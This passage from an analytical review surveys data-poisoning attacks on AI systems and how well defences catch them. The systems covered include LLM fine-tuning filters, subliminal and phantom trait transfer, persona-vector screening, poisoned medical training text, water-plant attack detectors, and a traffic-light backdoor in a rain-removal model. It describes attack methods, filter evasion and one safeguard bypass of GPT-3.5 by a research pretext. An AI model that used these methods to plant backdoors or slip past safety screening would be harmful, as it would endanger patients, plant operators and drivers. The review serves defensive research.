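| Filter | Instructions only | Responses only | Both |
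|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% | 38.8% | 14.3% |
| DATE | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | – | – | 4.1% |

Five of the ten configurations found no poisoned examples. DATE's 40% recall is misleading because its precision was only 2%. The poisoned examples seem to have shared only five instructions, and the researchers removed duplicates before running the detectors, so DATE probably found two of the five. Removing duplicates may also have removed the best evidence of poisoning, since counting the instructions would have shown that the same few recurred about 20 times each.

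CVDD identified poisoned responses much better than chance, probably because they contained a mathematics question where the clean ones contained a solution. It still left about 60 poisoned examples in the data, and in the same study 50 were often enough for the attack to work.

The judge did no better than chance. Its precision implies that it flagged about 4 poisoned examples and 230 clean ones, between 4% and 5% of each group. Its instructions were to check whether each example served the task of solving problems. This was the right question, but the poisoned examples looked too much like ordinary mathematics for this to help.

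### Why a good AUROC can hide a useless alarm

Image generators are also fine-tuned on people's preferences. People choose the better of two images made from the same prompt, and training pushes the generator towards the kind of image they chose. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on these preference data called BadReward. As with Nightshade, the attacker alters an image faintly so that an encoder gives it the features of something else. The attacker then pairs it with a visibly worse image, and honest annotators choose the altered one.

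Reading a small data set by hand does not help much in finding poisoned samples. Three annotators checked each of 120 poisoned pairs for anything odd, and they flagged only one in their combined verdict.

Duan and colleagues also tried six statistical audits. The best one measured how far the chosen image's representation $r$ lay from the average of clean images, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d = \sqrt{(r-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(r-\mu)}$$

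Here $\mu$ is the average of the clean images and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. A gap from $\mu$ counts for more in directions where clean images vary little. Two other audits used a reward model, a network trained on clean data to predict which images people prefer.

| What the audit scored | AUROC | Poison caught at a 1% false positive rate | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the chosen image from the clean average | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
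| Reward gap between the two images | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Reward for the chosen image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Distance, using the difference between the two images | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |

The remaining two audits did worse than guessing.

An AUROC of 0.808 can go with a recall of 6.4% because AUROC summarises performance across all alarm thresholds, while recall is measured at one. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A tester draws the curve by lowering the threshold step by step and plotting recall against the false positive rate. The area underneath equals the chance that a poisoned sample scores higher than a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect filter gives 1.

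The area therefore averages over every possible threshold, including many that no company would use. Imagine 100 clean samples with scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and two filters that score the poison differently:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the poisoned samples | All 80.5 | 60% above 100, the rest spread evenly from 1 to 100 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Poison caught at a 1% false positive rate | 0% | about 60% |
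| Poison caught at a 20% false positive rate | 100% | about 68% |

Filter A scores every poisoned sample above most of the clean ones, but it scores 20 clean samples even higher. A company that cannot discard a fifth of its data would therefore catch none of the poisoned samples with this filter. The best BadReward audit behaves more like filter A than filter B.

These experiments used about 44,900 clean pairs. If an attacker added 900 poisoned pairs, an audit with a 1% false positive rate would remove about 58 of them and 449 clean pairs, leaving 842 poisoned pairs. At a 5% false positive rate, it would remove about 2,245 clean pairs and leave 686 poisoned ones, or 1.6% of the remaining data. In a related test, where the attacker also controlled the labels, poisoning 1.5% of the pairs shifted the reward model's scores as much as any other share the researchers tested.

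Even the 0.808 may overstate how well the audit detects poisoned images. The clean images came from many generators and the poisoned ones from only one or two, so the audit may partly have detected which generator made each image.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

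1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Delete every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. Nothing in them mentions cats.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student then often names cats more than it did before. A person or a judge who read the lists would find only numbers.

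The teacher's instruction slightly changes which numbers it picks. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work on teachers with different favourite animals. In that work, when each teacher always chose its most likely token, the teachers' lists differed at only a few tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the loss largely removed the subliminal learning effect.

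In these experiments, the effect usually occurs only if the student starts from the same base model as the teacher. One explanation is that the two share accidental links between numbers and animals, so learning to imitate the teacher's numbers also makes the student favour cats. A different model would have different links. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen model on numbers written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

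Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in other ways too. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction, was in every training example and test question, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. With a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9%. In both cases, it was only about 13% when they tested the model without the system prompt. The effect was also generally weaker when LoRA added very few or very many parameters, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model.

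These conditions are only somewhat reassuring. LoRA is popular because it takes little compute, and a company may well use the same system prompt in training and deployment. Companies also fine-tune models on text written by other copies of the same model, which subliminal learning requires.

*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) reports that a teacher model's liking for an animal can pass to a student model through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, not only through numbers. For dolphins, the student's preference rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. The teacher and student were again the same model. The paper concludes that filtering by content is not enough, and suggests that a company could record which model wrote its data and test that model for unwanted traits.

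Word lists fail for a similar reason. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a student model learned from a teacher model, with tokens on a standard 403-term blocklist left out of the loss. All five toxic words tested still became far more likely in the student's output, because most of the related tokens that carried the effect were not on the list.

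Weckbecker and colleagues filtered the data by influence scores, which worked for some combinations of model and animal but failed for others. Removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole samples, probably because only about a tenth of the tokens carry the signal. Their most reliable method compared teachers with different traits to find the tokens that differed. A defender who does not know who wrote the data, or why, could not use this method.

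### Poison that survives content filtering

Draganov and colleagues adapted the idea to an ordinary fine-tuning set of 52,000 instructions and answers. The poisoned answers were short and looked harmless, and all references to the subject the attacker wanted to promote had been filtered out. Unlike the number lists, the poisoned answers affected models from other families. Google's Gemma 3 wrote them, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini learned the bias.

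The researchers first tested their two filters on cruder poisoned samples. One compared word frequencies with a reference set, and the other was a language-model judge. Both caught every example that contained an inserted trigger word.

Neither filter caught more than 6% of the new poisoned samples, even when the researchers told the judge the target and explained exactly how the attack worked. The simpler versions of the two filters had flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean data set, so this recall is about what chance would give.

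A third defence used another model to rewrite every answer. The results show how often GPT-4.1 mini named the promoted subject when asked for its favourite thing of that kind. After training on clean data, it almost never did.

| Promoted subject | Poison caught by the informed judge | Success after removing 10% at random | Success after the judge | Success after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
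| Catholicism | 1.4% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 2.3% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Joseph Stalin | 2.8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. That seems too harsh for rewriting, which cut three of the four success rates by at least half. However, rewriting failed completely in the fourth case, and none of the models ended up clean.

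Spectral signatures and activation clustering, the two filters from 2018, also failed to stop the attack. This failure counts less against them because both filters need a majority of clean examples for comparison, and every example in the main data sets was poisoned. A classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped one of the four attacks.

Few attackers could control a whole data set. Draganov and colleagues found that the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples produced about the same bias as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. For backdoors, the 250-document study found that the number mattered more than the share. If Draganov and colleagues' result holds more widely, a company could weaken the kind of poison they studied by mixing in clean data from other sources, but this would do little against an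 ordinary backdoor.

Testing the finished model may also work better than reading the data. Asking one biased model simple questions about its favourite things exposed the bias in every test, although the same method raised a false alarm 30% of the time on a clean model. It worked much less well when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

### Persona vectors

When harmful data looks harmless, a defender could examine how a model represents the data instead of the text itself. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced a promising way to do this. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

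*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to find one. The defender needs only a description of the trait in ordinary words:

1. Use the description to collect two groups of responses from the model, one that shows the trait and one that does not.
2. Record the activations for each response and average them within each group.
3. Subtract one average from the other. The result is the persona vector $v$ for that layer of the network.
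4. Repeat for other layers, and keep the layer where adding the vector changes the model's behaviour most.

The defender can then score training data before any fine-tuning. For a prompt $x$ with the training response $y$, the model first writes its own response $y'$. The score is the difference between the two along the trait's direction:

$$s = v \cdot \bigl[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\bigr]$$

Here $a$ stands for the average activations. In a model with only two activations and a sycophancy vector of (1, 0), the score is 1.5 if the training response gives (2.5, 4) and the model's own response gives (1, 2). The second activation also differs, perhaps because the responses differ in style, but it does not affect the score. A high score means the example would pull the model towards sycophancy. An example scores about zero if it is no more sycophantic than the model already is.

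The same vector can track a model during training. The defender runs each checkpoint on a fixed set of prompts and measures how far the average activations have moved since the start:

$$\text{drift} = v \cdot (\bar{a}_{\text{now}} - \bar{a}_{\text{start}})$$

If the drift rises steadily, the developer can stop training and inspect the data. The developer can also add the vector to the activations during fine-tuning. The model then doesn't have to change as much in that direction to fit the data, which could protect it even if no one identifies the bad examples.

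### How well persona vectors hold up

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to independently replicating the data screening. It used four data sets, each half ordinary data and half bad data, which contained abnormal opinions, insecure code, harmful medical advice or mistakes in mathematics. Fine-tuning on such narrow data can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

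The researchers scored every example, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model and used a second language model to rate how "evil" or sycophantic the retrained model was. The removals substantially lowered the rating in every setting, and the results were broadly similar for two models. The researchers' method, which combines persona vectors with influence scores, worked best. The plain persona score did about as well as ordinary influence scores in many settings and was eight times faster, taking 142 seconds for 1,000 examples.

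This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Half of each data set was bad, far more than most attackers could manage, and much of the bad data was obviously bad. When harm is this visible, simpler filters can work too. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found that a score for how harmful each example looked could also identify the examples that mattered most for emergent misalignment.

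Other groups have found similar vectors in more models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied four traits and found vectors for them within the first 0.22% of one model's pre-training. These early vectors still changed the behaviour of the finished assistant, which suggests they reflect something stable in the model.

Persona vectors measure some traits less well than others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used them to predict how strongly a system prompt would bring out each trait. They explained 73% to 90% of the variation for five traits, including toxicity and empathy, but only 56% to 57% for sycophancy and another trait, and 34% for hallucination. A company screening for invented facts would therefore have a weaker signal than one screening for toxicity, though scores on training data might behave differently from scores on prompts.

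More seriously, drift tracking could miss misalignment caused by full fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, who fine-tuned a model on insecure code. The model moved along the misalignment direction when they used LoRA, but not when they trained all the parameters on the same data. Yet full fine-tuning can also produce misaligned models. In one such run, pushing the model away from the persona direction raised the rate of broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, so steering a model away from the trait could make this kind of damage worse.

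A defender also has to name the traits in advance. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested eight persona vectors on two kinds of training text that taught a model false facts, one of which made it misbehave more widely. Only the sycophancy vector separated the two kinds for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. If individual documents vary by that standard deviation and their scores are roughly normal, the AUROC for telling the two kinds apart would be only about 0.57 to 0.65.

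The researchers do not expect the same signal in text written another way, and they point out that the method cannot flag harms nobody anticipated. For example, a company that screened for sycophancy, dishonesty and toxicity would have no particular reason to catch the poison made by Draganov and colleagues unless it also thought to check for an unusual fondness for the United Kingdom.

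## Tests in medicine, plant control, visual inspection and driving

Medical reference works already list which drugs treat which diseases, so a program can check a model's claims against them even if nobody has guessed what an attacker would falsify. A company screening for unexpected traits lacks this advantage. Some of the clearest evidence that a small amount of poisoned data can do harm also comes from medicine.

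### False medical articles in training data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) studied the Pile, a public collection of training text. Most of its medical terms appear in articles from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical research, but many come from Common Crawl, an unchecked copy of the open web.

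The group used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to write false medical articles. They got round its safeguards by telling it that the articles would help research on preventing misinformation. They asked for text that contradicted accepted medical practice but read like a legitimate paper. Producing 50,000 articles averaging 600 tokens each cost less than $100.

They then trained language models from scratch. The smaller ones had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 31.4 billion tokens, with false articles making up 0.5% or 1% of the text. The larger ones had 4 billion parameters and were trained on 104.7 billion tokens, some with much less poison. Human reviewers read the models' completions of short prompts, such as the name of a treatment followed by "risks".

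The smallest share of poisoned tokens that significantly increased harmful responses was 0.001%. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* puts this at one million tokens out of 100 billion, from 2,000 false articles about vaccines. At the group's costs, an attacker could produce that many articles for about $4. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8%. A smaller share might also do harm, but the group's reviewers would have had to read many more passages to detect it.

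This attack needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about vaccines may get a harmful answer. The loss curve would be very unlikely to reveal the attack. By the earlier formula for average loss, this share of poison would raise the curve by only 0.00005 even if each poisoned token added five units of loss, and fluent articles would probably add much less.

### Why medical exams missed the poison

Researchers at NYU Langone tested their models on seven standard benchmarks, five of them medical. According to the institution, the most popular open-source benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models.

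One reason exam scores don't reveal the poisoning may be that an exam covers many subjects and the poison affects only a few. MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, has 1,273 English test questions. If 1% of them concern the poisoned subject and the poison makes the model fail half of those, the score falls by half a percentage point. But a score near 50% on a test this long typically varies by about 1.4 points by chance. The exams are also multiple-choice, and a model might pick the right option but still give bad advice when it writes freely.

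*Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (published in 2025 as *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*) reports that models gave more harmful advice about drug combinations as the number of poisoned fine-tuning samples rose, but their scores on medical benchmarks stayed level.

### A check on the model's answers

Alber and colleagues' main defence does not examine training data. It checks what the finished model writes, using a knowledge graph, which is a database of medical concepts and the relations between them:

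1. GPT-4 reads a passage from the model and turns each medical claim into a triplet, such as "metformin, may treat, type 2 diabetes".
2. A smaller language model matches the terms to the closest concepts and relations in the graph.
3. The program looks for the triplet in the graph. If it is missing, the program treats the claim as false and potentially harmful.

A separate step handles negative statements by reversing the result whenever the program detects a negation. For example, "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" is true, but the matching step tends to ignore the "not" and look for a triplet in which aspirin does treat it. The graph has no such triplet, so without the reversal the program would label the statement false.

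The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages with a precision of 80.3%, for an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures look strong, but the accuracy, the share of all passages it classified correctly, was only 78.1%. From these numbers one can work out what share $h$ of the test passages was harmful. The check missed $0.081h$ and wrongly flagged $0.919h \times 0.197/0.803 = 0.225h$. Together these errors made up 21.9% of the passages, so

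$$h = \frac{0.219}{0.081 + 0.225} \approx 0.71$$

About 71% of the passages were therefore harmful. False alarms made up 16% of all passages, or about 56% of the harmless ones. A program that flagged every passage would have had an F1 score of about 83%, almost as high as the knowledge graph's.

In normal use, most answers would presumably be harmless. If 100 of 1,000 answers were harmful, the check would catch about 92 of them but also flag about 508 of the 900 harmless ones, or 56%. The way GPT-4 extracts the claims may cause some of these false alarms. With manual extraction, the false positive rate, calculated the same way, is about 22%, though apparently on a different mix of passages.

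The graph is also incomplete. It contains 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets, or about 19 triplets per concept, so it probably lacks many true claims. An alternative from the US National Institutes of Health was worse and matched only about 11% of the harmless claims.

An attacker might also poison the graph. Alber and colleagues used a graph that a program had compiled from PubMed articles. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether someone could corrupt such graphs with machine-written text.

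Alber and colleagues tried three other remedies on poisoned models with 4 billion parameters:

- telling the model to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harmful answers;
- finding a relevant PubMed abstract and adding it to the prompt;
- fine-tuning the model on 16,407 medical questions and answers.

None of the three methods significantly reduced the harm. The tests were rudimentary, and the models had not learned to follow instructions, so a commercial chatbot might respond better to all three.

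### How close this is to clinical use

The models were small and only completed text, whereas a hospital would probably use a much larger model with further training and perhaps access to patient records. The experiment still resembles real use in one important way, because web pages are an obvious way to get false articles into training data.

An attacker who can alter a finished model might not need to poison its training data, and a filter on that data would not help against such an attack. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted a false medical fact into a model and found that the error spread to related answers (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*).

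*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that hospitals should not use benchmarks as their main safety signal. It recommends testing models with deliberate misinformation and checking their answers against biomedical databases. It also argues that, for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, malicious instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note are often a more urgent risk than poisoned training data.

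### Poisoning a water plant's attack detector

Industrial control systems use small computers called controllers to read sensors and operate pumps and valves. If an attacker makes the level sensor in a full tank give a low reading, the controller may keep filling the tank until it overflows. Some plants therefore use a neural network to look for sensor readings that are inconsistent with each other.

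Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, studied detectors based on autoencoders, which engineers retrain as the plant changes. If $y_{k,i}$ is the reading of sensor $i$ at time $k$ and $\hat{y}_{k,i}$ is the autoencoder's rebuilt value, the error at that time is the largest difference among the sensors:

$$r_k = \max_i\,|\hat{y}_{k,i} - y_{k,i}|$$

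The detector raises an alarm only if $r_k$ stays above a threshold $\tau$ for several readings in a row, so a brief spike does not set it off. Data that cause no alarm go into the next round of training, so the detector filters its own training data. An attacker who keeps $r_k$ just below $\tau$ can therefore gradually change what the detector accepts.

The simpler of the group's two attacks does this by repeatedly moving towards the false reading that the attacker eventually wants to use. If $y_p$ is the last poisoned signal that the detector accepted and $y_a$ is the target, the attacker tries

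$$y_{\text{new}} = y_p + \rho\,\frac{y_a - y_p}{2}$$

The factor $\rho$ starts at 1, shrinks after an alarm and grows again after a success. Suppose the sensor on a full tank reads 80 cm, and the attacker wants the detector to accept 40 cm. The attacker first tries 60 cm. If that raises an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller change, perhaps to 70 cm. Once the detector has trained on that reading, a full step would bring the reading to 55 cm. The attacker can work out these steps in advance on a private copy of the detector. The second attack uses gradients to find the false signal that would bring the detector closest to accepting the target.

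The data came from SWaT, a small water treatment plant built for research in Singapore. It recorded 51 sensor and actuator values every second for seven days of normal operation and four days of attacks. Kravchik and colleagues chose seven attacks that falsify a tank's level, and let the attacker control only that one sensor. These are the results for detectors that examined different numbers of readings together:

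| Readings examined together | Attacks hidden, simple method | Poisoned samples needed, simple method | Attacks hidden, gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1–11 | 6 of 7 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1–31 | 5 of 7 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4–35 | 5 of 7 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5–39 | 4 of 7 |

Each poisoned sample is a whole stretch of sensor data. For three of the attacks in the table, the group lowered the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1, on data scaled to between −0.5 and 0.5. At 0.2, two of these three attacks needed only one or two poisoned samples.

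*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), an earlier paper, found that an autoencoder detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the SWaT data, but soon afterwards two of the same researchers hid most of the attacks they tried. The later detectors modelled only three or four signals for each attack, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

### The defences against gradual poisoning

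Kravchik and colleagues tested three defences, all of which make the detector harder to mislead:

Lowering the threshold forces the attacker to take smaller steps, and below a certain threshold the attack the researchers examined most closely became impossible. They report that a threshold of 0.05 caused no false alarms on the SWaT data, but those data cover only eleven days. If false alarms occur independently, eleven days without one are still compatible with a rate of about 100 a year.

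The table shows that examining more readings together usually slows poisoning, but the simple attack still succeeded six times out of seven with 30 readings. Attack detection worsened only slightly, with the F1 score falling from 0.846 with single readings to 0.828 with 30.

A defender can use two detectors, one that examines short stretches of data and one that examines long ones, and either can raise the alarm. The group tested this only on artificial waves. Hiding a change of 0.5 took 8 poisoned samples against the short detector, 5 against the long one and 62 against both. The original training data were as long as 10 such samples, so an attacker had to supply more than six times that amount to evade both detectors.

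All three defences slow the attack, so normal changes may undo the poison while the attacker is still adding it, and an operator is more likely to notice. The group also limited the network's output values, which stops an attacker from teaching it to accept arbitrary readings, however long the attack lasts.

In the experiments, the attacker knew the detector's parameters and retraining schedule, which is a severe but not unrealistic assumption when governments attack infrastructure. However, the attack programs needed too much computation to run in real time.

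The group also had no access to the plant, so it altered recorded data. In a running plant, the controller would react to each false reading and change the other signals. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) added a test on a simulated chemical plant in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* and showed that this feedback makes poisoning harder.

### Why slow wear looks like slow poisoning

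A plant cannot avoid this risk by refusing to retrain. Kravchik and colleagues cite work on two sets of SWaT data, recorded at different times, in which normal changes made a detector trained on the older data useless.

These changes can look exactly like an attack. If dirt on a level sensor lowers its reading by 1 cm a week, an attacker who lowers the reading at the same rate produces the same record. An engineer cannot distinguish the two from that record alone and needs other evidence, such as a measurement of the tank by hand. A second sensor helps only if the attacker cannot also reach it, and Kravchik and colleagues point out that sensors in the same place often share the same protection and supplier.

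Intrusion detectors for computer networks have a similar problem, because a new program can change what normal traffic looks like. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish this kind of change from poisoned data. They started with detectors that already contained a backdoor, which let malicious traffic with a hidden trigger pass as harmless. An engineer choosing data for the next round of training would want to keep the new program's traffic but reject anything with the trigger.

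Their test replaces important parts of a sample with values from other traffic, then measures how much the detector's score for "malicious" changes. If $\bar{s}_0$ is the original score and $\bar{s}_m$ is the average score after $m$ replacements, the change in per cent is

$$100 \times \left|\frac{\bar{s}_m - \bar{s}_0}{\bar{s}_0}\right|$$

A score that goes from −4 to 5 has changed by 225%. Poisoned samples should change most, because the replacements damage the trigger that made them look harmless.

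The group left Gmail traffic out of the training data so that it could represent a new program. With 100 replacements, the score changed by about 225% for poisoned samples, 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. The threshold that best separated poisoned from clean samples across the tests was about 140% to 160%, which is close to the Gmail average, so it might also reject a lot of legitimate new traffic.

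Two older methods did worse. DUBIOUS, which detects triggers, caught 96% of poisoned samples in familiar traffic but made the wrong decision on 72% of samples in the Gmail test. CADE, which detects drift, could not reliably distinguish drifting samples from poisoned ones in a test on Android programs.

The method may not help a water plant much, because it works by breaking a trigger and the gradual poisoning of a level sensor has none. The tests also used much more poison than a careful attacker might, with a trigger in 5% of the harmless training samples for network traffic and a poisoning rate of 2% for Android programs.

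### When purification erases the defect

Factories use cameras to find scratches, cracks and missing components. An attacker who can add a faint perturbation to the camera's images may hide a defect from the detector. Purification with a diffusion model, described earlier, seems a natural defence.

Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, found that using a diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations can also erase the defect. A model trained only on images of sound products tends to generate images of sound products. The added noise obscures both the perturbation and a small scratch, and the model then fills in the area with normal-looking surface, so the detector receives an image of an undamaged part.

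More noise removes more of both. The AUROCs are for CFA, a leading detector, averaged over 15 kinds of product and material in MVTec AD, a standard set of inspection photographs. The attack changed each pixel by at most 2/255.

| Steps of noise added, out of 1,000 | AUROC, ordinary images | AUROC, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.992 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.932 | 0.227 |
| 25 | 0.896 | 0.424 |
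| 50 | 0.853 | 0.503 |
| 100 | 0.787 | 0.532 |
| 300 | 0.630 | 0.496 |

Without purification, the attack made nearly every defective product look more normal than the sound ones. With 100 steps of noise, the detector did only slightly better than guessing on attacked images and became much less reliable on ordinary ones. None of the tested settings preserved the defects while removing the perturbations.

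Cao and colleagues' own method, AdvRAD, uses this loss of the defect to detect it. It adds 100 steps of noise to the original image $x$ to get $x_k$, then estimates the clean image in a single step:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x_k - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_k}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_k, k)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_k}}$$

AdvRAD compares the model's output $\tilde{x}$ with the input $x$ and treats a large difference as a sign of a defect. If the model has replaced a scratch with smooth metal, the difference is large where the scratch was. The method therefore doesn't need to distinguish the defect from the perturbation.

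Its average AUROC was 0.939 on ordinary images and 0.811 on attacked ones, but on attacked images of cables and pills it was only 0.39, which is worse than guessing. On another set of photographs, an adaptive attack that took the random noise into account lowered the average from 0.813 to 0.739. The AUROC for candles fell to 0.462.

All of these attacks alter images that the camera sends to a trained detector. Cao and colleagues did not poison the training data, and AdvRAD might be vulnerable to that kind of attack. An attacker could put photographs of scratched parts among those of sound ones, so that the diffusion model learned to reproduce scratches. The difference between $\tilde{x}$ and $x$ would then be small for a scratched part, and the detector would probably pass it.

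The result also suggests that a purifier trained only on sound parts may remove cracks from a company's training images, which is a problem if the company needs a generator that can draw cracked parts. Bhat and colleagues' purifier, described earlier, added noise for 75 steps, which is between two settings in the table that noticeably reduced the detection of defects. The two models may add noise at different rates, so the comparison is approximate.

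### Turning a red light green

Rain and snow on a camera can hide objects on the road, so some driving systems use a generative model to remove them from the image. In 2019, Ding and colleagues showed that poisoned training data could make such a model also change a traffic light in the image. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (2021), a survey, describes how they did it.

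The model learns from pairs of images, with a source that shows a scene in the rain and a target that shows the same scene without it. Ding and colleagues added a red light at a random place in the source and a green light at the same place in the target. The model learned to turn red lights green while removing the rain.

Engineers would probably notice if every red light changed colour. The survey explains that an attacker can avoid detection by using two kinds of training pair: some in which a red light with a trigger, such as an unusual mark, becomes green in the target, and others in which an unmarked red light stays red. A model trained on both would pass a road test on ordinary traffic lights and fail only at a marked one.

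Monitoring the model's loss would be a poor way to detect this poison. A traffic light measuring 20 by 40 pixels covers about 0.04% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image, so the wrong colour hardly affects the average loss over the whole image. A filter that compares entire images could miss it for the same reason.

Paired data allow a more specific check, in which a company runs a traffic-light detector on both images and rejects any pair in which the light's colour differs. This should work whether or not the attack uses a trigger, if the detector can recognise the light through the rain. However, it would not catch an attacker who removed a pedestrian from the target image. To catch that, the company would need to check every kind of object that matters for driving, or look for any difference between the images that rain could not cause.

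Filtering the training data would not protect a rain-removal model from attacks on its input. *Potential Auto-driving Threat* (2022) describes an input perturbation that reduced the quality of restored images by 26.4% without any poisoned training data. Whether the training data was poisoned or the input was perturbed, a car that also used the original camera image would have a second chance to recognise a red light.

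### Recorded data and working systems

These experiments used recorded data, benchmark photographs or models that the researchers had trained themselves, and none was a field trial. Kravchik and colleagues call a test on a real research plant a "natural next stage" of their work. Their later simulation was a step in that direction, but three of its four authors also wrote the first paper, so it was not an independent replication.

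*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compared eleven detectors on SWaT with contaminated training data. Testing more detectors helps show whether a weakness is specific to autoencoders, but SWaT's eleven days of recordings from one small plant cannot cover a year of wear, repairs and changing seasons.

The experiments also cannot show how often anyone tries to poison such systems, because the researchers decided how much poison to add and when. A success rate of six attacks out of seven applies only once an attacker controls a sensor. Estimating the yearly risk to a plant would also require data on how often attackers gain that control.

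## What it would take to rely on these defences where failure can injure people

Before a company operates a chemical plant, a railway signal or a weapon, it often has to produce a document called a safety case. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, defines this as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

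Suppose a hospital wants a language model to suggest drug doses. Its safety case might claim that poisoned training data will not lead to a dangerous dose, and support this with four smaller claims:

1. Few people can add to the training data.
2. A filter removes most of the poison they might add.
3. Too little gets through to change the model's advice.
4. A pharmacist or a separate program stops any dangerous dose that the model still suggests.

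Each claim needs its own evidence, and a benchmark result could support only the second. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, says the whole argument must be "indefeasible", which roughly means that no new information is likely to overturn it. A benchmark result is easy to overturn, as happened with SPECTRE, which caught nearly all the poison in its tests until another group designed an attack to evade it.

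### The failure rates that safety standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. It grades each protective function, such as a switch that stops a pump when a tank is full, by how rarely the function fails. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, engineers estimate the probability that a function fails when needed if it is needed at most once a year, and the number of dangerous failures per hour if it is needed more often or continuously.

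The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with these limits as the instrument maker PR electronics lists them:

| Level | Chance of failure each time it is needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
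| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on how much the risk has to fall. If a tank would overflow once in 10 years without a safety switch, and the company can tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years, the switch may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which corresponds to SIL 2.

A filter with 98% recall misses one poisoned sample in 50, which looks like SIL 1. But the switch's rate counts the occasions on which somebody needed it, whereas recall counts samples. The matching occasion for a filter is a whole attack, and the attacker decides how many samples an attack contains. Suppose a filter with 90% recall misses each poisoned document independently:

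| Poisoned documents supplied | Average number that get through |
|---|---|
| 250 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 250 |
| 3,000 | 300 |

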